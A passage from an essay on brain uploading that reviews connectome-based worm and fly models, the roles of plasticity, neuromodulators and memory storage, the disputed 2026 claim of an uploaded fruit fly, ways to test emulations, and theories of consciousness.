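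This is strong evidence that the worm's wiring, with standard assumptions about its neurons, doesn't predict how signals travel, but weaker evidence about why. The engineered worms moved at about a fifth of the normal speed or less, and Randi and colleagues acknowledge that some of the disagreement could come from bad assumptions in their model. They also suggest that drifting neuropeptides may suit an animal this small but be slower or weaker in a large brain. But mammals also have neuropeptides, including in the cortex.

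One response is to add a second map, such as the map of the worm's neuropeptide signalling in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023). Someone building an emulation could use both maps, but they would then be copying more than the wiring.

### The fly

The fruit fly is the best case for wiring. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled 127,400 neurons of the adult fly's brain using the connectome, a prediction of which transmitter each neuron releases, and one very simple kind of neuron. Each neuron has a voltage *v* and a total input *g*, which change according to

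*dv/dt* = (*g* − (*v* − *V*₀))/*T* and *dg/dt* = −*g*/*τ*.

Without input, the voltage leaks back to its resting value *V*₀, which is −52 millivolts. If it reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, resets, and raises or lowers the *g* of each neuron it connects to by an amount *w*. The size of *w* is the number of synapses between the two cells multiplied by 0.275 millivolts, and its sign depends on the transmitter. Shiu and colleagues chose only the 0.275 themselves. They took the other numbers from earlier measurements and models, and used the same values for every neuron.

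Shiu and colleagues tested the model mainly on feeding. A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, MN9 fired in every run. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 versions, which shows that the response depended on the specific wiring.

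In the model, activating a little-understood group of taste neurons suppressed MN9, which was surprising because researchers had thought these neurons made flies seek out low concentrations of salt. When Shiu and colleagues used light to activate the neurons in real flies, the flies became less likely to extend the proboscis to weak sugar. The effect disappeared with strong sugar, which also agreed with the model.

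Altogether, 91% of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test were correct. That figure includes a trial of 106 types of neuron, in which they predicted whether activating each type would lift the proboscis. They were right about 101 types, or 95%, but only 14 types had any effect, so answering "no" every time would have been correct for about 87% of them. Excluding this trial, they put the model's accuracy at 84%, which is still impressive for a model with a single adjustable number.

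The model leaves out electrical junctions, neuropeptides acting at a distance, differences in neuron shape, and internal states such as hunger. Its neurons stay silent until excited, whereas many real neurons fire all the time, so it can't show what happens when one neuron silences another that was already active. Its mistakes tended to involve these omissions. For example, it failed to predict that a neuron called Usnea is needed for feeding. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea works through neuropeptides, and when they disabled a gene that cells need to make neuropeptides, the flies behaved as if Usnea itself had been silenced.

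The worm and fly results conflict less than they seem to. Randi and colleagues measured how strongly each neuron in the worm's head affects every other neuron there. Shiu and colleagues mostly asked yes-or-no questions about two short pathways in the fly, for feeding and for cleaning the antennae, which run from known sense organs to known outputs. Fast reflexes like these may well have evolved to rely largely on synapses. Shiu and colleagues expect their model to do badly on circuits with a lot of neuromodulation, and they cite the worm results as a reason.

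In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) instead used training to estimate the missing information. They built a network with the wiring of 64 cell types in the fly's motion-detecting pathways, comprising 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. The wiring left 734 numbers unknown, such as how quickly each type of cell responds and how strong a single synapse is between each pair of types. To find these, they trained the network to detect motion in video clips, without using any recordings of neural activity from flies.

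Some visual neurons respond more to light getting brighter and others to light getting dimmer. Taken together, the best ten of the trained networks correctly predicted this preference for all 32 cell types where experimenters knew the answer. They also identified the T4 and T5 cells, which are known to detect the direction of motion. Both the wiring and the training mattered. Networks with the right wiring but random values for the unknown numbers still predicted the responses to brightening and dimming well, but were poor at predicting which cells detect direction.

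Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 networks with identical wiring on the same task. In the living fly, a cell called T4c responds to upward motion. It did so in some of the networks, but in others it preferred downward motion, and in a third group it had no preference. The same wiring could therefore support opposite behaviour in the same cell. The networks with the correct preference performed best, but only slightly, with an average task error of 5.297, compared with 5.316 for those that preferred downward motion and 5.357 for those with no preference. Recordings from one cell can help a lot in identifying the more accurate networks, because those with the right preference in T4c also had the right responses in two of the cells that feed it.

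Lappalainen and colleagues think their approach works best when each neuron connects to few others, as is usual in brains. They tested this on artificial networks that recognised handwritten digits. They gave a second network the wiring of the first, but not its connection strengths, and trained it on the same task. The correlation between the two networks' activity was 0.85 when each neuron had 10% of the possible connections, and 0.38 when it had 80%. When the second network also received rough estimates of the connection strengths, the correlation stayed above 0.9 at every density of connections. Their fly model left out electrical synapses and neuromodulation, and covered only one of the visual system's jobs.

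The training poses a problem for uploading. Lappalainen and colleagues could fill the gaps in the wiring diagram because they knew what the circuit was for. Nobody could write down the equivalent task for the parts of a person's brain that hold her opinions or her sense of humour. The method is also a kind of reverse engineering, which supporters of copying without understanding had hoped to avoid.

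Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, inferred a function from fly wiring without training a model. He argued from the connections that six cell types in the fly's visual system belong to a circuit for seeing shapes, and left the prediction for experimenters to test. He too drew on knowledge of how visual systems work.

More recent work on the worm combines wiring with recordings. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) describes a model of a core group of neurons that control forward and backward movement. Its designers stimulated the simulated neurons one at a time and compared the results with Randi and colleagues' measurements. With no stimulus, the model settled into a state that favoured moving forward, a bias that other researchers had also found in the worm. This is progress,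 but the model covers only a small part of a small nervous system, and its designers used data about activity as well as anatomy. The short summary of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* calls the shortage of good experimental data the main barrier to better emulations, ahead of hardware and algorithms.

### Plasticity rules

Neither fly model can learn while it runs. Lappalainen and colleagues adjusted their network during training and then left it fixed, and in Shiu and colleagues' model every *w* stays the same for ever. In a living brain, synapses change with experience according to plasticity rules. The simplest rule goes back to the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that a connection grows stronger when the cells on both sides of it are active together. A modeller can write this as

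Δ*w* = *η* × *x* × *y*,

where *x* and *y* are the activity of the sending and receiving cells and *η* sets the speed of learning. Suppose a fly smells banana each time it tastes sugar. The cells for the smell and the cells that extend the proboscis are active together, the connections between them grow stronger, and eventually the smell alone makes the proboscis extend.

If an experimenter gives the same lesson to a model with fixed synapses, its voltages change only temporarily. In Shiu and colleagues' model, voltages and inputs decay with time constants of 20 and 5 milliseconds, respectively. Once the model has settled, it is in the same state as before the lesson, so its hundredth lesson has the same effect as its first. Such a model can hold information briefly if its neurons keep one another firing, but it loses the information when they stop. Shiu and colleagues mention a similar model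 that reproduced a ring of fly neurons known for this kind of sustained firing.

An upload with fixed synapses might have the original person's old memories, if they are stored in the wiring, but it could not form lasting new ones. It would be nearly useless as a researcher because it couldn't remember yesterday's experiment. To design superintelligence, uploads would need the plasticity rules, which govern how synapses change, as well as the connectome.

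A still image of a brain doesn't show its plasticity rules, just as a photograph of a chess position doesn't show how the pieces move. The rules are also more complicated than Hebb's formula. Some changes at a synapse fade within seconds, while others last for hours or longer and depend on the cell making new proteins. Over days and weeks, neurons also grow new synapses and lose old ones. Experimenters can't easily observe these changes in detail, because electron microscopy destroys the tissue and so shows each synapse only once.

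Supporters can reply that plasticity rules may be much the same in everyone, so neuroscientists could learn them from other brains and add them to each person's wiring diagram. This is plausible for the general form of the rules, but drugs, stress and lack of sleep affect how well people learn, so the rules must depend on the brain's chemical state. An upload with slightly wrong rules might seem normal on its first day but become less like the original over months.

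The definition of a minimal emulation in Zanichelli and colleagues' report requires nearly all the neurons, an accurate connectome, different types of cell and activity on the timescale of neurons firing. Unlike the roadmap's level 4, it does not include synapses that change, so a system could meet the definition without ever learning anything.

### Where the brain stores memories

A copy of the wiring might at least preserve old memories, depending on how the brain stores them. Long-term memory doesn't seem to need continuous activity. *Structural brain preservation* (2024), a review of methods for preserving brains, cites operations in which surgeons cool patients until their brains' electrical activity stops, yet their long-term memories and personalities survive largely intact. The memories must therefore depend on some lasting structure, which makes recovering them from preserved tissue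 more plausible. But that structure might be the pattern of synapses, or it might be molecules inside the cells.

Most neuroscientists favour the view that synapses store long-term memories. Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019), in *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, report that the vast majority of studies support a role for synapses, but that conclusive evidence is still lacking. However, when some brain cells are cooled, the tiny spines that carry many of their synapses disappear, then return in the same places when the cells warm up. Something other than the spines must have preserved the information about where they were.

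Of the 312 neuroscientists surveyed for *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025), 70.5% agreed that long-term memory lies primarily in lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths "rather than in molecular or subcellular details". People often cite figures like this in favour of connectome-only uploads, but the question was about where *most* of the memory is, and it included synaptic strengths along with the wiring.

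Agreement was lower on more practical questions. Only 45.6% thought it possible in principle to read a specific memory, such as the route through a maze, from a static snapshot of a whole brain, and 32.1% disagreed. The snapshot in the question included the state of individual biomolecules, so it was far more detailed than a connectome. A majority also thought that reading out a memory would require knowing the types and locations of at least some individual biomolecules.

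Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues then asked about a brain preserved with chemical fixatives and deep cooling, assuming the procedure had worked perfectly. The median estimate was a 41% chance that the brain would retain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. The answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so few respondents gave an estimate near the median.

The respondents also estimated the probability that a preserved brain, together with recordings from other members of the species, would be enough in theory to create an emulation with the original's long-term memories. The median estimate was 40%, rising to 62% if engineers also had electrical recordings from that individual's own cells. Many of these neuroscientists evidently think that individual brains differ in ways that even a detailed structural scan would miss. Their median dates for a successful emulation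 were 2045 for the worm, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human.

These are opinions, and the sample wasn't representative. The survey drew 33 responses from specialists in memory storage, about 12% of those it reached, and 279 from people who had submitted work to a conference on computational neuroscience, about 7%. One of the three researchers works for the European Biostasis Foundation, which has an obvious interest in preservation. But the invitation described the survey only as being about the neuroscience of memory, so it probably didn't attract enthusiasts for uploading in particular.

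### Hormones and the body

The brain also responds to chemicals made elsewhere. Mandelbaum points out that a connectome leaves out the steroid hormones from the adrenal and sex glands, such as testosterone, which predicts aggression. Common antidepressants act on serotonin and don't target the connections between neurons. He quotes Joshua Morgan and Jeff Lichtman, themselves supporters of connectomics, as accepting that drugs can quickly cause sleep, excitement or hallucinations "probably without any modification to the connectome".

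These examples show that an emulation needs some representation of the brain's chemistry, but not that engineers must copy the exact chemistry of one moment. A person stays recognisably herself as her hormone levels rise and fall each day, so an upload could perhaps start from typical levels. Stable traits are harder to reproduce this way. If one person is calmer than another because her neurons carry more of some receptor, a typical value would give her upload the wrong temperament.

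Mandelbaum doesn't think embodied and extended theories of mind raise a comparable difficulty. He accepts that a brain in a vat couldn't think if these theories are right, but he argues that they restrict an upload's surroundings, not the hardware it runs on. The worm simulations support him, since their builders have added a body and surroundings while the nervous system remains unfinished.

His reasoning works well for limbs and eyes and less well for glands. Engineers could probably simulate an adrenal gland more easily than a brain, but the simulated hormone would need receptors to act on, and a wiring diagram doesn't show which cells have them.

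### Mandelbaum's dilemma

Mandelbaum uses the evidence about neuromodulators and hormones to construct a dilemma for supporters of uploading:

1. A connectome records which neurons connect, and leaves out neuromodulators, hormones and the chemistry inside cells.
2. Differences in these can change a person's mind while the wiring stays the same.
3. If functionalism is true of the whole mind, then some of the causal roles that make up the mind must belong to things smaller than neurons.
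4. If nothing at that finer level plays the required role either, functionalism is false of part of the mind, and that part depends on the biological material itself.
5. In the first case emulation is much harder than its supporters suggest. In the second, no computer model can reproduce the whole mind, however detailed it is.

Mandelbaum calls the first position subneural functionalism. He argues that it is bad for uploading, which was supposed to save effort by letting engineers copy the brain's functional parts and ignore the rest. The smaller those parts are, the more engineers must scan and understand. The second position is the biological theory of consciousness, which he considers a serious possibility but does not claim is true.

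Premises 1 and 2 are well supported, but the evidence for them favours subneural functionalism over the biological theory. Testosterone and serotonin matter in these examples because of what they do to neurons, and a program can include a variable that does the same thing. Showing that the material itself matters requires a separate argument about conscious experience.

It is also unclear how much harder subneural functionalism would make emulation. Mandelbaum says that the relevant properties might be far below the neuron, perhaps even subatomic. The evidence from worms, flies and drugs suggests only that a model needs neuromodulator concentrations, each cell's receptors and plasticity rules, which belong around levels 4 to 7 of the roadmap's list. Most participants in the 2007 workshop had already guessed that emulation would require a level between 4 and 6.

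Hanson makes a similar point in a blog post, *J. Phil. Critique of Ems*. He writes that every discussion of emulation he has seen in more than three decades has considered how much structure inside the neuron to scan, and has accepted that more detail means more work and later emulation. He adds that nearly everyone expected the pattern of connections alone to be insufficient, so he regards this part of Mandelbaum's argument as true and long known.

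The roadmap supports what Hanson says about the people who planned emulation in detail. But Mandelbaum's criticism does have a real target in Seung's book *Connectome: How the Brain's Wiring Makes Us Who We Are* (2012), which he cites. A former student of Mandelbaum's also complained in a comment on the post that Hanson had skipped the argument about consciousness.

Hanson's reply defends the supporters' record but doesn't reduce the work an emulation would require. If an emulation needs receptors, neuropeptides and plasticity rules, then mapping synapses is only part of that work. Hanson can easily accept this, since he allowed up to a thousand years for neuroscientists to learn how brain cells handle signals, but people who hope to be uploaded in their own lifetimes can't wait that long.

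## How to tell whether an upload has worked

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, announced that it had uploaded an animal using little more than a wiring diagram. Its co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross posted a video in which a virtual fruit fly walks across sand towards slices of banana, stops to clean dust off itself, then reaches the banana and eats. Dots in the shape of a fly's brain flicker beside it. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg (2026), called the fly "a real uploaded animal". The announcement reached millions of people, but few of them could have checked the claim, and it isn't obvious what test they should have used.

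### How Eon's fly works

Two days later the company published a technical explanation, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). Its engineers had joined together Shiu and colleagues' model of the fly's brain, Lappalainen and colleagues' model of its visual system, and NeuroMechFly, a virtual fly body with 87 joints that runs in a physics simulator. The program repeats four steps:

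1. Something happens to the body, and the program activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model. Sugar on a leg activates taste neurons, and virtual dust activates touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae.
2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds of simulated time, and signals spread through its roughly 140,000 simplified neurons.
3. The program reads the activity of a few neurons that Eon's engineers picked by hand. Most are descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain towards the body. One called oDN1 sets the forward speed, DNa01 and DNa02 steer, others start grooming, and the motor neuron MN9 starts feeding.
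4. Pre-trained controllers turn these signals into movements of the joints. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what it senses, and the cycle begins again.

The controllers could already produce walking because their developers had trained them to imitate real flies. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the ventral nerve cord (the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord) coordinate the legs, and Eon's model has none of them. A fly also has more than 1,000 descending neurons, and Eon uses a handful. The visual system's activity has so little effect on the virtual fly's behavior that Eon calls it "decorative".

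Eon compares its descending neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake, which let an observer predict where the car will go without simulating the engine. This is a reasonable way to build a model, but the realistic leg and mouthpart movements that impressed viewers came from the controllers. The launch text, which Human Progress reposted as *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, describes the behaviours as "driven by the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics". This is true only in the sense that the brain model determined which ready-made behaviour ran and the direction of steering.

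Andregg also claimed "91% behavior accuracy" for the uploaded fly. *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer*, an article in The Verge, says that nobody had explained the figure. The number matches the share of testable predictions that Shiu and colleagues' brain model got right in 2024, and Eon Systems' *Upload the Human* attributes it to that research. The model had no body then, so the figure can't measure how accurately the virtual fly behaves.

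### Why a short script could have made the same video

Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston, the neuroscientist who led the survey about memory storage, suggests in *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* that Eon could have replaced the whole brain model with a few rules: groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward. The script would need another rule to steer the fly towards the banana, but the video would look much the same. NeuroMechFly's developers had already published a similar-looking video of their virtual fly finding its way around without a connectome.

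The Carboncopies Foundation promotes research on brain emulation. Its *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that a simulated body can hide faults in the brain model, because the body's controllers will turn even a noisy or badly timed signal into a tidy step. The virtual world was also very simple. The fly met dust, then a trail to follow, then food, and there may have been only one sensible thing to do at each point.

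Some of the angriest critics want uploading to succeed. Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, had advised Eon privately. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026) quotes him as saying that Eon ignored his most important advice, which was not to claim an upload without "damn good evidence". Hanson, another of Eon's advisers, reposted the comment. In a longer statement, Hayworth accused the company of trying to steal a future victory from the researchers who are still measuring how fly neurons behave. He expects a genuine upload to come with a similar video one day, but with all of its 100,000 or more neurons doing what they would do in a real fly.

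Andregg replied to The Verge that he doesn't "think of uploading as a binary concept" and that there are different levels of upload. Philip Shiu, who created the brain model and is now Eon's head of engineering, was more cautious. He told The Transmitter that the system was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model (*'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*).

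Andregg is right that uploading comes in degrees. But the species level in Sandberg and Bostrom's ranking requires learning, and Andregg says that this fly can't form long-term memories. It can't reach the individual level either, because it was built from data on several animals and has no single original to resemble. Zeleznikow-Johnston objects that if a model this incomplete counts as a partial upload, so does any model that uses some anatomical wiring, including Shiu and colleagues' model before Eon gave it a body.

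Eon's technical post is much more careful than its announcement. It lists most of these limitations and warns against treating the fly as proof that structure alone is enough to recover all of a fly's behaviour. But it gives no measurements of how well the virtual fly matches a real one, and no paper with such measurements seems to have followed.

### The digital sphinx

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, a University of Washington team released a virtual animal with the brain of a worm and the body of a fly. *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a warning that a realistic walk proves little.

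Brunton and colleagues began with a model of the worm's 302 neurons, and used the number of synapses between two neurons to set the strength of their connection. Their virtual fly has 148 sensors that measure the positions and movements of its legs and body. They fed these readings into the worm's 82 sensory neurons at random, ignoring what each neuron does in a real worm. An artificial neural network then translated the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the 42 motors in the fly's legs. They trained only this network, using deep reinforcement learning, in which a network tries out actions and adjusts itself to earn a higher score. Its score depended on how closely the virtual fly's joint movements matched those of real walking flies.

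The sphinx, a simulated fly body controlled by a model of a worm's nervous system, learned to walk realistically, with the right joint angles and coordination between legs. But worms have no legs, and a fly has more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons in total. Brunton and colleagues call their own model "scientifically meaningless".

The sphinx is not a replica of Eon's fly. The Transmitter reports that Eon also used deep reinforcement learning to join its components, whereas Eon describes connections chosen by hand and controllers trained to imitate flies. But both the sphinx and the fly got their ability to walk from software outside the connectome. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist who worked on the visual model that Eon used, told The Transmitter that any random network connected to NeuroMechFly in this way might produce a walking fly.

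Brunton and colleagues make a similar claim about the sphinx, but didn't test it. The journal eLife published three reviews with *The digital sphinx* in August 2026, and one reviewer asked for the missing control. The team could have shuffled the worm's connections, or replaced its brain with a random network or some other simple system, and then retrained the translator. If the fly had still walked just as well, that would have shown that its walking didn't depend on the worm's particular wiring.

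Without this control, we can't rule out that the worm's brain was useful. Worms wriggle and flies step rhythmically, so two reviewers suspected that the translator was using a real rhythm in the worm's circuits. Brunton and colleagues attribute the rhythm in their simulated neurons to feedback from the stepping legs. That is plausible, but they would need to run the control to test it. One of these reviewers also doubted that a worm's connectome would do as well at a task such as visual navigation.

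Even so, realistic walking fails as a test of emulation. Brunton and colleagues needed only one example of the wrong brain producing the right behaviour, and a worm circuit would still be the wrong brain even if it supplied a useful rhythm. The reviewer who raised the harder task also asked how the team would have known that the model was meaningless if they hadn't built it that way on purpose. A company that puts a fly's connectome in a fly's body doesn't know beforehand whether its model is meaningless.

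### What matching behaviour can show

The argument against relying on behaviour is quite general:

1. Any test records what a system does in a limited number of situations.
2. Systems that work in different ways can do the same thing in all of those situations.
3. Such systems may do different things in other situations.
4. So a model that passes the test may not work as the brain does, and may behave differently outside the test.

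Premise 2 is easy to establish. For any finite list of situations and correct responses, a programmer can write a program that looks up each response in a table. The program passes perfectly but contains nothing like a brain. In the roadmap's terms, the outputs match even though the rule *F* that updates the model is unrelated to the brain's rule *f*.

A supporter of uploading can fairly reply that this is true of every scientific theory. Any finite set of observations fits more than one theory, and scientists still learn a great deal from observations. The useful question is how likely a wrong model would be to pass. By Bayes' rule, passing a test multiplies the odds in favour of an emulation, as against some rival explanation, by

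*P*(pass | emulation) / *P*(pass | rival).

If a script would almost certainly have produced Eon's video too, the video is hardly any evidence that the program emulates a brain. Passing a test that scripts and random networks nearly always fail would be much stronger evidence.

Someone who only wants an upload to do a job might not care how it works, but she can't test it on every task in advance. Like the remade video game, a system that has only matched past behaviour may fail in situations its builders didn't think of.

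### Better tests

In an October 2026 preprint, *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues reported a fly model with many of the controls that Eon's lacked. Its network has 172,433 neurons from the brain and nerve cord of one female fly. They kept Shiu and colleagues' neuron settings and didn't train the network. They put it in the NeuroMechFly body with two fixed rules, one that turns smells and approaching objects into sensory activity and another that turns leg motor neuron activity into steps.

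Twenty virtual flies, each with different starting conditions, searched nine arenas for 32 odour sources hidden behind walls. Minnick and colleagues repeated the trials with a rewired network, in which each neuron kept its number of connections but had different partners. They also repeated them with a network in which they had disabled the mushroom body, a brain region important for smell and learning.

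| Version | Share of odour sources reached |
|---|---|
| Measured wiring | 95% |
| Rewired network | 18% |
| Mushroom body disabled | 11% |
| Random walk at the same speed | 7% |
| The fly's own leg commands, replayed with its senses off | 2% |

The measured wiring reached every source in 161 of 180 runs and the rewired network in only 2, so a perfect run is about 80 times as likely with the measured wiring. This is good evidence that the fly's particular connections matter to the result. But a short program that turned towards the stronger smell and avoided walls might do equally well, so the result isn't good evidence against every rival explanation. The stepping also still comes from the rule for moving the legs.

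Researchers can make the comparison with rewired networks stricter. *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) describes a series of increasingly constrained random networks. In the strictest version, each neuron's synapses move to new partners only within groups of similar wiring length. If the real connectome still outperforms this version, its advantage can't come merely from a realistic mixture of long and short connections.

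Tests of what happens inside the model are more revealing. Minnick and colleagues wrote down in advance what should happen when they stimulated each of 15 pathways with a known role in behaviour. Seven pathways met these criteria. Some failures pointed to a missing part. The giant fibre, a neuron that triggers a fly's escape, did not activate the motor neuron it drives in the animal, because part of that link is an electrical junction the map leaves out. When the team added a connection by hand, the signal got through.

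The DNa02 pathway passed its test but turned the virtual fly the wrong way. Stimulating DNa02 on one side produced more activity in the leg motor neurons on that side, as the written criterion required, but the virtual fly turned away from the stimulated side, whereas a real fly turns towards it.

The model also represented smells badly. In a real fly, an odour activates 5 to 10% of the Kenyon cells, neurons in the mushroom body that help to tell smells apart. In the model, each of two test odours activated 68% of them, and mostly the same ones. To bring the figure close to a real fly's, the team had to weaken one class of synapse to 15% of its original strength. Someone watching a virtual fly walk towards a smell would have no reason to suspect these faults.

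Critics of Eon's fly proposed similar checks. Zeleznikow-Johnston asks whether Eon's model had the compass found in real flies, a ring of neurons in which a patch of activity moves round as the fly turns. The Carboncopies Foundation would go much further and score an emulation by whether its neurons fire in the same patterns and sequences as a living fly's, including when the fly isn't performing a task. It has also called for a minimum set of standardised tests of fidelity. Randi and colleagues' measurements already provide a test of this kind for the worm, and their own wiring model failed it.

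Damage and drugs make good tests because they push a system into states its designers may not have anticipated. If destroying a certain group of neurons makes a fly stop feeding but doesn't affect its walking, deleting the same neurons from an emulation should have the same effect. A script has no such neurons to delete. In a connectome-only upload, a drug would have no receptors to act on. The modeller could add the drug's known effects by hand, but then the test wouldn't show whether the model can predict them.

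Learning is a demanding test too. Minnick and colleagues added a rule by which dopamine weakens certain synapses in the mushroom body, and the virtual fly came to avoid a smell that it had previously approached. But training on one smell weakened the original network's response to a second smell just as much, so the network had not learned anything specific to the first. Testing only the trained smell would have missed this problem. The effect depended on which smell was used in training only after the team adjusted the overactive synapses.

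A simple way to catch a model that has memorised its answers is to test it in a new situation, which is more informative than repeated success in a familiar one. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined a later craze for videos in which fly connectomes appear to play computer games. One showed a fly playing *Beat Saber*, a game of hitting blocks in time to music. Its creator said that the model had learned one track too closely and couldn't play others. The model also made little use of visual input.

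Some philosophers would set a stricter standard than any of these tests. *Duplicating the Brain* defines a duplicate as a system with the same relevant measurable properties and causal processes as the brain, whereas a simulation shares only a mathematical structure with the brain. A program that stores a neuron's voltage as a number could predict every recording correctly and still not be a duplicate. This difference would matter most if a biological theory of consciousness were true.

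### Comparing an upload with the original person

The tests on flies check whether a model works like a fly in general. A similar test of an uploaded grandmother would not show whether the upload works like her in particular. The Carboncopies Foundation would call a model generic if it lacked the individual's own memories or synaptic strengths.

An upload is hard to test because nobody can observe what the original person would have done. If the scan destroyed her brain, she isn't there to compare. If she survived it, she and the upload started having different experiences straight away. Even a perfect copy would not do exactly what she did, since people answer the same question differently on different days, and tiny differences between two brains can grow.

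We have to compare how much an upload's answers differ from the original person's with how much that person's own answers vary over time. Suppose a woman answers 1,000 questions before the scan about her opinions, her memories and what she would do in various situations. A month later she answers them again, and 800 of her answers are the same. Her sister, guessing on her behalf, gets 550 right. An upload that agrees with her on about 800 questions matches her answers as well as she does herself, while one that agrees on 600 is not much better than her sister.

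An upload that matched her first answers to all 1,000 questions would be suspicious, because she couldn't match them all herself. It might be repeating a record of them. The testers therefore need to withhold some of her answers from the engineers. Otherwise, a language model trained on her diaries might pass as easily as an emulation of her brain.

The total can also hide an important error. The upload might match her on 800 questions but get nearly everything about her children wrong, while she changed her own answers only about restaurants and politics. Small biases are also easy to miss. If she would lend money to a friend half the time and the upload would do so 60% of the time, no single decision would look out of character. Detecting the difference would take hundreds of decisions, and a person may not make that many about the things she cares about most.

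Comparing the upload with the original person gets harder over time, because the original would also have changed, by an amount nobody can measure. Researchers could look at how much other people change over the same period, but those people haven't had the experience of waking up in a computer. If the upload becomes withdrawn, the cause might be a fault in its simulated neuromodulators, or it might be the way the original person would have reacted to learning that she was an upload.

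### Whether verification is impossible in principle

Some critics go further and argue that a result in computer science rules out verifying any upload:

1. An upload is a program, and the original brain is equivalent to one.
2. The upload has worked only if the two programs give the same outputs for every possible input.
3. No general method can decide whether two programs do this.
4. So nobody can ever verify that an upload has worked.

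Premise 3 is true. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. For any program *P*, let program *A* run *P* and then print 1, and let program *B* just print 1. *A* and *B* give the same output exactly when *P* stops. A method that could always decide whether two programs were equivalent would therefore solve Turing's problem, so no such method exists.

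The conclusion doesn't follow, because the theorem rules out only a method that works for every pair of programs, and it may still be possible to settle a particular case. A program is equivalent to an exact copy of itself, so once engineers had one good upload, they could check a copy on another computer bit by bit.

The theorem also depends on programs that can use unlimited memory. If one system has *n* possible states and the other has *m*, together they can be in at most *n* × *m* pairs of states. A checker can start both systems, try every input from every pair they reach, and compare the outputs. It will eventually run out of new pairs, and the comparisons will then show whether the two systems always produce the same outputs. A brain's voltages vary continuously, but noise blurs very small differences, so a finite number of states is probably enough to describe its behaviour to any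 useful accuracy.

Premise 2 is also too strict. A woman who gives the same answers only 80% of the time isn't equivalent to herself by that standard. An upload needs to produce each kind of behaviour about as often as the original would, within some tolerance, over a limited period and in situations it might actually meet. For finite systems, whether it does so is computable.

In practice, no one could confirm that an upload matches the original brain by checking every possible state. If each of the 302 neurons in the worm *C. elegans* could only be on or off, there would be 2^302, or about 10^91, possible states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The checker would also need a complete description of the original brain, and if engineers had one they knew was correct, they would already have solved most of the problem.

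They could instead check the parts and try to work out how far the whole might go wrong. Suppose that the model adds an error of at most *ε* at each step, and that the system multiplies any existing error by at most *L*. Then the error *e* obeys

*e*(*t*+1) ≤ *L* × *e*(*t*) + *ε*.

If *L* is 0.9, old errors fade and the total error never exceeds 10*ε*. If *L* is 1.1, the upper limit on the total error after 100 steps is about 138,000*ε*, which is too large to be reassuring. This method might suit parts of the brain that damp disturbances. Where small differences grow, engineers would have to compare patterns of behaviour over many runs.

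Testing a random sample of situations gives a weaker guarantee, but one that engineers could obtain. If an upload passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, they can be 95% confident that it would fail fewer than about one in 1,000 tests of the same kind. The restriction to tests of the same kind is a serious limitation for an upload that is supposed to think for centuries of subjective time, because its testers cannot sample the situations it would face over those centuries.

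## Whether an upload would be conscious

An upload could pass every behavioural test and still feel nothing, because it would tell its family it was glad to be awake whether or not it felt glad.

The objection is short:

1. Phenomenal consciousness depends on particular biological machinery, as well as on how a brain's parts are organised.
2. An upload copies the organisation and runs it on a computer, which doesn't have that machinery.
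3. So an upload may have no experience.

Premise 2 is nearly true by definition, so the dispute is about premise 1. The conclusion includes "may" because nobody has established premise 1. If it is true, a more detailed model wouldn't help, because engineers might need actual serotonin rather than a variable that serves the same function.

### What the main theories imply

In *Everything and More*, Mandelbaum compares three theories of what makes a mental state conscious, two of which suit uploading well. According to higher-order thought theory, a state becomes conscious when the person has a thought about it. A twinge in someone's knee is conscious only once another of her mental states represents her as having it. The theory requires only that one state monitor another, which many kinds of mechanism can do. Mandelbaum notes that someone could hold the theory and deny that monitoring is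 a matter of function, but he can't think of anyone who does.

According to global workspace theory, information is conscious when it is available to many mental processes at once. A driver who sees a red light can brake, mention it to her passenger or work out how late she will be. In human brains, sensory and frontal areas may compete over which information becomes widely available. Mandelbaum considers this competition a detail of how human brains work, and a computer could make information just as widely available by other means. If either theory is true, an upload that copies the right functional relationships will be conscious.

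The third is the biological theory, whose best-known defender is Ned Block, a philosopher at New York University. On this theory, consciousness arises from the way a nervous system converts information back and forth between electrical and chemical forms, and the neural hardware is essential. A computer running an upload would calculate the results of these exchanges without any neurotransmitter crossing a synapse.

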